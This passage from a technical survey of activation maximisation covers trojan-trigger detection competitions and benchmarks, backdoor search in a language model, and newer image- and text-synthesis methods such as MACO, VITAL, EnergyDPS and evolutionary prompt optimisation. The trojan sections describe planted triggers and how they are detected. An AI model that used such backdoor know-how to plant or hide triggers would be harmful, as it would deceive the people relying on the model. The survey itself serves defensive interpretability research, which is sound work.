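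*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) had found a similar weakness in automatic detection, where a program decides whether a network contains a trojan. TABOR was only 53%, 50% and 50% accurate on three kinds of trojan whose triggers vary with the photograph, including an image filter. A method that searches among the network's internal features instead of pixels averaged 94%. These scores measure only detection, so they don't show that a person could recognise the style from what the search finds.

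### The 2024 competition

Casper and his co-authors invited other researchers to beat 49% in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and the organisers planned to survey 100 people about each entry. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries, in this order:

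1. Yun and colleagues improved the method that retrains a generator, and set a new record. UNIST (2024), their university in South Korea, attributes the result to careful tuning of the settings and better visualisation.
2. Moore and Shriver first learned a patch, with a penalty for looking like the target class. A captioning tool then described the patch, and a diffusion model, which generates images from text, redrew it to match the description.
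3. Nicolson's TextCAVs produced words instead of pictures. The method turns descriptions of concepts into directions in the network's activation space and checks which of them would raise the class logit.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow used Prototype Generation with a cosine objective in place of the logit.

Some of the errors are easy to see in the captions Moore and Shriver published. The captions describe a yellow object with a face, a clownfish, a green star, a fork, a hamburger (for the sandwich) and doughnuts. They call the strawberry only "a piece of fruit" and describe the apple as a blue and green object in someone's hands.

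All four captions for styles are wrong, and two seem to describe the target class instead of the trigger. The jaguar style makes the network output "vizsla", a breed of dog, and the caption describes a dog standing in grass. Elephant skin leads to "ice cream", and the caption describes a plate of food with bananas. The penalty for resembling the target class apparently didn't remove everything connected with that class. Redrawing can make such an error worse, because the diffusion model turns an unclear patch into a clear picture of whatever the caption describes.

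### Four secret triggers

The organisers had planted four more natural-feature trojans, whose secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants could use any method and had one guess for each trojan.

According to MIT CSAIL, Nicolson named all four, as did Yun and colleagues. Tagade and Rumbelow named the spoon, the carrot and the chair but missed the potted plant. Moore and Shriver also named three, but guessed a basket instead of the carrot. An entrant who used SNAFUE named one.

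This was an open search, so a vague resemblance was not enough. If each trigger had 100 equally plausible objects, random guessing would get at least three of the four right about once in 250,000 attempts. Prototype Generation came last of the four in the main ranking, but this result is good evidence that its pictures can reveal a real fault.

The result is harder to attribute to the pictures alone. Entrants were researchers with months to work on the problem, and they could test a guess by showing the network photographs of spoons, for example. That would be a sensible way to use a synthesised picture, but it differs from asking crowd workers to identify a trigger at sight. The results page also lists only successful entries, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed. Nicolson found all four triggers by testing descriptions, without synthesising any images, though this method can find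 only triggers that someone has thought to describe.

### How a strong feature hides a weak one

When Tagade and Rumbelow maximised the logit, the pictures mostly showed the strong, ordinary features of the target class, which hid the weaker planted feature.

For example, suppose each wing in an image adds 3 to the "cicada" logit, each fork adds 1, and the image has room for 12 objects.

| Contents of the image | Logit | Cosine with the weights (3, 1) |
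| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 wings | 36 | 0.95 |
| 9 wings and 3 forks | 30 | 1.00 |
| 6 wings and 6 forks | 24 | 0.89 |
| 12 forks | 12 | 0.32 |

The image with the highest logit contains no forks, because every fork would take the place of a wing. Someone who saw this image would correctly conclude that the network recognises cicadas by their wings, but would learn nothing about forks.

A photograph of a dinner table, however, contains no wings. If "cicada" starts at 0 and the leading class has a logit of 0.5, a single fork is enough to change the answer, even though no fork appears in the maximising image. The same problem could arise without a planted fault. A network might rely on wings when they are present and on a much weaker cue when they are absent, and the maximising image would show only the wings.

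Making many pictures doesn't necessarily help. A researcher who follows the 2023 benchmark's procedure and keeps the ten with the highest logits will probably discard any picture that contains forks.

Tagade and Rumbelow therefore switched to a cosine objective, which rewards the right proportions rather than large amounts. In the example, wing and fork have weights of 3 and 1, so the cosine is highest when the image has three wings for every fork. The best image now includes the weak feature, fork.

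The change only partly helped Tagade and Rumbelow, and the example suggests one possible reason. Replacing three of the 12 wings with forks raises the cosine by only about 5%. If each fork added 0.3 instead of 1, the best mixture would be ten wings to one fork, and the gain over wings alone would be about 0.5%. A search that stops early or has a strong regulariser could easily miss a gain that small.

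A penalty on ordinary features, like the one Moore and Shriver used, addresses the problem more directly. If the penalty lowers the value of each wing by 2.5, a wing is worth 0.5 and a fork is worth 1, so the best image is all forks. But their method needs example images of the target class to define which features are ordinary, and such a penalty could hide a fault whose trigger looks like the class.

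Masking isn't inevitable. The CPPN search of 2023 also maximised the class logit, but most people still recognised the fork in its pictures. In practice, a search doesn't always find the image with the highest logit, and representing the image differently may lead it to one where the weak feature is visible.

### Planted and natural faults

An investigator with a real network has a harder task than the participants had. In the main test, the researchers made pictures for a class they knew to be faulty, and one of the eight options was always right. Someone auditing an ImageNet classifier would have to search 1,000 classes without knowing whether any had a fault. The benchmark also included no questions about classes without faults, so it doesn't measure how often people raise false alarms.

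Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than natural faults. But they also caution that failing on 12 trojans isn't strong evidence that a method is useless.

They also used SNAFUE to look for natural faults in a ResNet-18. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five classes it was most often confused with and searched for real images that, when pasted into a photograph of the first class, would make the network classify it as the second. Pasted images of cats, for instance, made the network classify envelopes as cartons. Of 50,000 pasted images, 3,451 (6.9%) raised the share of the intended wrong answer by at least 50 percentage points. In a control test with patches cut from photographs of the wrong class itself, 10.4% did.

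The method mostly failed with unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make clothing look like traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural images had an effect that large. But these results, like the baseball patches from the activation atlas, come from tests on photographs. They confirm that a synthesised patch can lead someone to a fault nobody planted, although pasted images are not quite ordinary inputs.

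Planted and natural faults are also less distinct than the benchmark implies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, describes "natural trojans", which a network learns by itself from misleading patterns in its data, such as cows always standing on grass. An attacker could exploit these much like planted triggers.

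Reese and his co-authors call trigger inversion, a search for the input that activates a trojan, arguably the most successful approach in the programme's detection contests. The method is close to activation maximisation, but the contests scored programs on detecting trojaned models and did not test whether people could name the trigger. They are less positive about learned directions. They trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a planted trigger word and could not conclude that any latent represented the trojan.

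More recent tests have moved further from synthesised images. *Pando*, a benchmark by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, evaluates tools such as sparse autoencoders on purpose-built models, with mixed results, but does not cover image synthesis. No trojan-finding benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the newer image-synthesis methods, so it is unclear whether those methods would do better than the 2024 entries.

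## Newer constraints, text and brain models, 2019 to 2026

Most of the tests so far used convolutional networks. The Distill method often fails on larger and newer models, including vision transformers. To keep pictures natural, three newer methods imitate the statistics of photographs instead of relying mainly on hand-made penalties. Other researchers search for inputs that excite neurons in language models and living brains, where they can't simply follow a gradient to the input.

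### MACO: moving waves without strengthening them

The Distill method builds an image from waves, adjusting both the strength (magnitude) of each wave and the position of its stripes (phase). Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to the class logits of a vision transformer in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. On average, the resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs, a problem the researchers had not seen in older networks such as VGG.

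Their method, MACO, therefore fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

φ ← φ + η ∂f/∂φ

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, φ holds the phases, and r holds the average magnitude of each wave over a set of photographs such as ImageNet. Fel and his co-authors cite experiments on perception in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

To illustrate the step, suppose a row of four pixels is the sum of a coarse wave of strength 2 and a fine wave of strength 1. Pixel n, counting from 0, has the value 2cos(πn/2 + φ) + cos(πn), where φ is the coarse wave's phase. The unit's activation f is the first pixel minus the second. At φ = 0 the slope of f is 2, so gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 moves φ to 0.2.

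| φ | Pixels | f | Sum of squared pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 2.96, −1.40, −0.96, −0.60 | 4.36 | 12 |
| 0.785 (the best value) | 2.41, −2.41, −0.41, 0.41 | 4.83 | 12 |

MACO keeps the sum of squares constant, so the search needs no separate limit on the norm. The 2009 method of Erhan and colleagues also fixed this sum, but MACO additionally fixes how it is divided between coarse and fine patterns, which could vary during the earlier method's search.

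This can hide what excites a unit most. Suppose another unit responds to fine stripes, with f equal to the first pixel minus the second plus the third minus the fourth. Its activation is 4 for every φ, and the picture still contains the coarse wave at twice the strength of the fine one, although the coarse wave has no effect on the unit. A search limited only by the norm would return pure fine stripes and reach an activation of 6.9. Fel and his co-authors acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, particularly when the network relies on a spurious feature.

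The full search takes 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1. At each step, it adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and enlarges a random crop, which covers about a quarter of the image on average. The researchers also average the gradient at each pixel over the whole search and use the result as a transparency mask that hides the areas the search hardly changed.

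They compared 500 class pictures per network with pictures made by the Distill method. In each cell below, MACO comes first.

| Measure | FlexiViT (transformer) | ViT (transformer) | ResNetV2 (convolutional) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from photographs of the class, inside the network | 1473, 1815 | 1097, 1817 | 1248, 1837 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | 231, 250 | 242, 258 | 313, 318 |
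| Share recognised by six other classifiers | 64–96%, 25–61% | 48–84%, 25–62% | 82–97%, 20–64% |

The researchers did not report the path-similarity check, and the distance in the first row is the closest measure to it in this evaluation. By this measure, MACO's pictures are closer to photographs than the Distill pictures are, but without a baseline from photographs of other classes, we can't tell whether they are meaningfully close.

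An experiment on FlexiViT suggests that MACO's fixed magnitudes help mainly when combined with crops and noise. With no crops, noise or mask, MACO's Fréchet Inception Distance was 325, slightly worse than the 313 of the Distill method without its transformations. With everything switched on, MACO's distance fell to 211 and the Distill method's to 259. The crops and noise also lowered the class logit from 11.7 to about 5, so the more natural pictures activated the class less strongly.

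Fel and colleagues then gave 174 people a version of the 2021 occlusion task, with two partly covered copies of each photograph. People who saw MACO's pictures without the mask had about 2.5 times the odds of choosing correctly compared with people who saw no pictures, and those who saw them with the mask had twice the odds. If people without pictures were right 60% of the time, for example, 2.5 times the odds would mean being right 79% of the time. The Distill pictures gave no significant benefit. The transformer's units were the hardest to interpret overall.

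This improves on the Distill method, but all the units were class logits, such as "broccoli" and "mushroom". Anyone who recognises broccoli in the picture can choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible. No group saw only the class name, and none saw photographs, so the study doesn't show that the pictures explain more than either would.

A later application suggests that, for transformers, the choice of what to visualise matters as much as the search. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, find the six neurons that contribute most to a prediction, use MACO to generate an image that maximises their summed activation, and match the image to a text description. They tested whether such images preserve the features behind the original prediction, and top-1 accuracy was 0.92 for a ResNet-50 but only 0.11 for a vision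 transformer. When they used sparse-autoencoder latents instead of neurons, the transformer's accuracy rose to 0.99, while the ResNet-50's fell to 0.83. The transformer's low score with neurons is more informative than the high scores, which are partly built in because the method selects neurons or latents that raise the score of the predicted class.

### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

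VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, optimises an image so that its activations have the same distribution as those of 50 reference images. The references are random training photographs with the right label when visualising a class, and the patches of training photographs that most excite the unit when visualising a hidden unit.

The loss compares sorted activations. Let z_k be the kth largest activation of one channel for the synthesised image, and z̄_k the average of the kth largest activations over the references. The channel's loss is

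(1/D) Σ_k (z_k − z̄_k)²

where D is the number of image positions. VITAL averages this over the channels of a layer and adds up the results for several layers, usually five. Total variation and L2 penalties remain as optional extras, with weights as small as 0.000003 for hidden units.

In the discussion of prototypes, averaging four photographs produced faint paws. Sorting each photograph's activations before averaging avoids this, because every photograph then gives 4, 0, 0, 0, and so does the average.

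| Synthesised image | Activations of the paw channel | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One paw, anywhere | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Faint paws everywhere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| No paw | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Four strong paws | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12 |

The loss now gives the worst score to the repeated motifs typical of activation maximisation. But it treats each channel separately and ignores position, so an image with the right amount of eye and snout in the wrong arrangement can still score well, unless channels in later layers respond to the face as a whole. Görgün and her co-authors attribute some unrealistic structure, such as in a picture of a Persian cat, to the local detail lost in this matching.

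Plain matching would also copy whatever tends to accompany a feature. If a hidden unit responds to ears and its reference patches also contain grass, the picture will contain grass. For hidden units, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before sorting. It estimates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a unit's output back through the network and divides it among earlier activations. A grass channel with activation 5 and relevance 0 then counts as 0, while an ear channel with activation 4 and relevance 0.5 counts as 2.

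Görgün and colleagues tested class pictures on three convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The table gives the share of pictures that the network assigned to the intended class, and then the share that CLIP, a separate model, recognised.

| Network | Distill method | MACO | VITAL | Photographs (CLIP only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 21%, 7% | 29%, 13% | 99.9%, 67% | 69% |
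| DenseNet121 | 16%, 5% | 9%, 9% | 99.9%, 59% | 71% |
| ConvNeXt | 60%, 3% | 66%, 7% | 99.97%, 64% | 66% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25%, 2% | 44%, 4% | 99.8%, 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17%, 10% | 25%, 18% | 90%, 56% | 66% |

VITAL's pictures are clearly much easier to recognise, but the size of the gap is less certain because MACO did far better in its original paper. There, other classifiers recognised at least 82% of MACO's ResNetV2 pictures, whereas in VITAL's tests a ResNet-50 recognised only 29% of the MACO pictures made from that same ResNet-50. The networks and implementations differ, so some of the gap may come from settings that suit one group's networks better than the other's.

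One would also expect high recognition from a method that copies the statistics of labelled photographs. When Görgün and her co-authors added 20 images from outside the class to the references, CLIP recognised 47% of the ResNet-50 pictures instead of 67%, while the network's own accuracy stayed at 99.9%. The network's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much of a picture comes from the choice of references.

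When they added relevance to class pictures, they found a related trade-off, which they describe as one between interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. The picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, lost its stem and kept little more than the cap and the colour of its spore print. The version without relevance is easier to recognise as a mushroom, but it includes parts that apparently matter little to the classification.

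The researchers also made pictures for 90 hidden units in ResNet-50 and compared their activations with those of the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture excites the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs. VITAL scored 0.56, the Distill method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. VITAL's pictures therefore excited the units about as much as the strongest photographs did, although the method never maximises the activation. Pictures from the other two methods usually excited the units less than the photographs did. The Distill pictures that Zimmermann and colleagues tuned for each unit in 2023 did not fall short in this way, which again raises the question of whether the Distill method and MACO were well tuned in this comparison.

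VITAL can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit by grouping its reference patches and making a picture for each group. The pictures for one ResNet-50 channel showed a burrito and a dog's body, and those for another showed a mattress and a racing car. As with the multifaceted pictures of 2016, the researchers choose the number of groups.

### What VITAL's user studies tested

In the main study, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name, rated how well pictures of hidden units matched the units' reference images, and described some class pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The descriptions are the strongest evidence, because participants weren't told the class name. The median similarity between their descriptions and the true class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods, on a scale where identical meanings score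 about 1. The ratings for hidden units are weaker evidence, because VITAL creates its pictures by matching images like the reference images.

In a smaller study, 42 people did an occlusion task. For class units, they chose correctly in 100% of trials with VITAL, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Distill method. For hidden units, the figures were 95%, 89% and 87%. The class-unit percentages fit 42 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO three answers. The task also seems to have been easy. In a pilot study with a similar design, Fel and colleagues found that people who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time, so they changed where they placed the covering square. The VITAL study had no such control group, nor one that saw photographs. The main finding of the experiments from 2020 to 2023, that photographs help people more than synthesised pictures do, has therefore not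 been tested directly with VITAL.

Görgün and colleagues did not report path similarity either. They showed that VITAL's pictures of five dog breeds land among photographs of the same breed when plotted by their activations in the second-to-last layer. This is a weaker check, and any comparison of activations favours VITAL because it matches activations by design. Comparing the layers that the loss leaves out would be fairer.

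### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of maximising

Zhou and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on a distributional view of interpretability, ask for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. They look for the distribution q that solves

minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q, and measures how far q has moved from p. The constraint requires the average activation to reach a chosen level m. The solution is

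q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where β grows with m. Each image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with its activation. The example below uses made-up probabilities for a feature that responds to feathers.

| Kind of image | Activation | Natural share | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feathers | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| Some feathers | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
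| Feathers filling the frame | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |
| Static that fools the unit | 6 | One in a billion | 0.00002% | 0.0005% |

Activation maximisation would return the static, because it has the highest activation. Here the static remains negligible until β reaches about 8, when it becomes as common as the feathers that fill the frame.

The gradient of the logarithm is ∂log p(x)/∂x + β ∂s(x)/∂x. These are essentially the two terms of the 2016 Plug & Play rule, with a feature's activation in place of the log-probability of a class. The newer part is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image x̂₀ from the current noisy image x_i, removes some noise as usual, and then adds a multiple of β ∂s(x̂₀)/∂x_i.

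The main experiments used a large convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and took features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. These experiments did not include a vision transformer or the path-similarity check. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the methods so that their pictures reached similar activations, which makes the comparison fairer. DiffExplainer, one of the rival methods, also uses a diffusion model but controls it through a learned prompt.

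| 100 random features | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Image quality (QualiCLIP) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Clarity of shared meaning, four human raters (1 to 4) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The raters saw four pictures per feature without knowing which method had made them. Their descriptions also agreed slightly more when the pictures came from EnergyDPS. But raters could agree on a clear meaning that was wrong, and they were not asked to predict the feature's activation on a new photograph. A diffusion model trained on photographs also has an advantage on measures of image quality, which is why Fel and colleagues had excluded learned priors from their benchmark.

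Equal activation doesn't guarantee that the visible content causes it. EnergyDPS follows the feature's gradient at every step, so it could raise the activation through changes too small to see, as adversarial examples do. Measuring the activation again after covering the part that seems to matter, or after removing fine detail, would help rule this out.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the samples towards a text prompt as well as the feature. The match with the prompt rose from 4 to 41 and the images changed their subject, while the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Many different natural-looking images can therefore excite the same feature about equally, and the prior or any extra guidance determines which one is produced. They acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural.

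### Searching for text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient ascent can adjust an embedding, but the result usually matches no token and so corresponds to no text. Replacing it with the nearest real token can lose most of the activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that a 2018 attempt on the language model BERT failed for this reason, though another group had moderate success with smaller models.

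In a 2023 LessWrong post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Jessica Rumbelow, co-author of "Prototype Generation", and Matthew Watkins described a related search for prompts that would make GPT models produce a chosen word. While examining how tokens cluster in embedding space, they found anomalous ones such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which some GPT-3 models could not repeat when asked, probably because these tokens were in the vocabulary but hardly ever in the training text. They found this fault as a by-product of the search, not through an optimised prompt that described what a unit does.

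Thompson and colleagues stay with real tokens and use the gradient only to choose which replacements to try. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing the token there changes the activation by roughly

(e_new − e_old)·g

Suppose g = (2, −1) and the current token, "cat", has embedding (1, 0). Replacing it with "tree" at (1.5, −1) should raise the activation by 2, and replacing it with "dog" at (0, 1) should lower it by 3. These are only linear estimates, and changing a token is a large jump, so the algorithm runs the model on the promising candidates to measure the actual activation.

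An unrestricted search produces gibberish, the textual equivalent of noise. The objective therefore includes a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable:

f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i −log P(t_{i+1} | t_1, …, t_i)

where t is a prompt of n tokens. Without the λ, the penalty is the average surprise per token, or cross-entropy. Its exponential is the perplexity. Since no single λ suits every feature, the method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once:

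1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. For every position in each prompt, use the gradient to pick the 512 most promising replacements.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced.
4. Run the model on all the variants and keep the best one for each λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds, restarting from a single prompt every 30 rounds.

The researchers applied this to Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. To find prompts that make "dog" the next word, they maximised the gap between its logit and the highest rival logit. They banned "dog" from the prompt because the search otherwise often repeats it.

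| Prompt | Perplexity | Logit gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 72 | −1.6 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 91 | 1.0 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 208 | 3.2 |

Just changing "a" to "your" makes "dog" the most likely next word, which is easy to understand. The largest gap, 4.6, came from a string of fragments with a perplexity of almost 19,000.

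For a hidden neuron in layer 10, the search found phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", as well as combinations and misspellings, such as "exmaple", that would be very hard to find in a collection of text. The neuron's strongest response was 10.2. Nearly all the prompts that produced activations above 5 related to examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations below 5. The optimised prompts therefore describe only the top half of the neuron's range, much as synthesised pictures describe image units best at their extremes. A single run is unreliable even there, because the highest activation reached in each of 60 runs from different random starts varied from 2.4 to 10.2. For another neuron, in layer 3, the prompts revealed no clear meaning.

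Thompson and colleagues also compared optimised prompts with dataset examples. They chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for text that aligned the model's activations with them. With no limit on fluency, the optimised prompts did better than the best examples from 100 million tokens of real text. When they kept only prompts about as predictable as ordinary text, the dataset examples did slightly better. The search is therefore best at finding unusual inputs that a dataset lacks, which is useful for finding faults but less so for explaining ordinary behaviour.

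They did not apply the method to sparse-autoencoder latents, but thought this would be a very valuable next step. *ADAPT*, the 2026 method mentioned earlier, does this.

### Images for living neurons

Hubel and Wiesel had to guess which images to show their cat. In 2019, three groups used artificial networks to choose the images instead. They couldn't backpropagate through an animal's brain, so they used two workarounds.

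Bashivan and colleagues, working with macaques, and Walker and colleagues, working with mice, built a model of the neurons first. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* explains such closed-loop experiments. Researchers show an animal natural images, record its neurons' responses, and train a convolutional network to predict the responses. They then run activation maximisation on the network, show the resulting images to the same animal, and measure whether the real neurons respond as predicted.

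Ponce and colleagues, also working with macaques, used neurons' firing rates to guide an evolutionary search over the codes of an image generator, without a model of the neurons. A similar search, guided by a classifier instead of a neuron, produced the fooling images of 2014.

In all three studies, the neurons generally fired more for the synthesised images than for the natural images used for comparison. This is stronger evidence than a high activation in an artificial network, because an image that exploited an error in the model of a neuron, as an adversarial example does, would probably not excite the real neuron as strongly.

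The result shows that researchers can control a neuron's response by finding an image that makes it fire strongly. In the model-based experiments, it also shows that the model's prediction holds well beyond the natural images used to fit it. As with artificial units, the result doesn't show what the neuron does the rest of the time.

The comparison with natural images also depends on how many the animal sees, and it can see only a small sample, which may well miss the photograph that excites the neuron most. *XDream*, which tests the generator-based search on artificial networks, addresses this by measuring activation relative to the strongest response to any image in ImageNet. It also estimates how close a random sample of a given size is likely to come to that maximum.

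The generator influences the result here, as it did in the 2016 pictures. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* uses the same kind of generator as DGN-AM. This generator can produce many mixtures of contours, colours and textures that resemble no particular object, so it restricts the search less than one that produces only complete objects.

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* compares two image generators on the same neurons. The researchers implanted electrodes in three visual areas of macaques, from the primary visual cortex to the inferior temporal cortex. In each session, the responses of a single neuron or a small group guided two searches at once, one through BigGAN, which generates realistic objects, and one through DeePSim, which is less constrained. The monkeys saw images from both searches in random order, each for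 a tenth of a second. Each image's score was the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. If both searches reach similar firing rates with images that look different, neither image alone describes what the neuron prefers.

### Images for human brain scans

Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow in small regions of the brain, each containing very many neurons, so an optimised image reflects a region's average response. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* used NeuroGen, a framework that connects BigGAN to a model that predicts brain responses. NeuroGen generates 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, finds the classes with the best predicted response, and adjusts the generator's remaining inputs by gradient. Measured responses also changed when people viewed the optimised images. Because the search starts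 by choosing among ImageNet classes, the result is always some mixture of familiar objects, whether or not the region responds to objects as such.

Synthesised images can also help to compare models of the brain. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* describes images designed so that their similarities to one another differ from layer to layer in GoogLeNet, rather than to maximise a response. A scan can then show which layer a brain region resembles most. This is hard with natural images because neighbouring layers represent them in similar ways.

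A 2025 study, *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, extended activation maximisation to the amygdala, a region deep in the brain involved in emotion. The researchers fitted models to predict the amygdala's responses from the activations of EmoNet, a network trained to recognise emotional content, and evolved images that excited the models of the whole amygdala or of its parts. These results describe the responses of the fitted models. Researchers could test whether the images excite a person's amygdala in the same way by showing them to people in a scanner.
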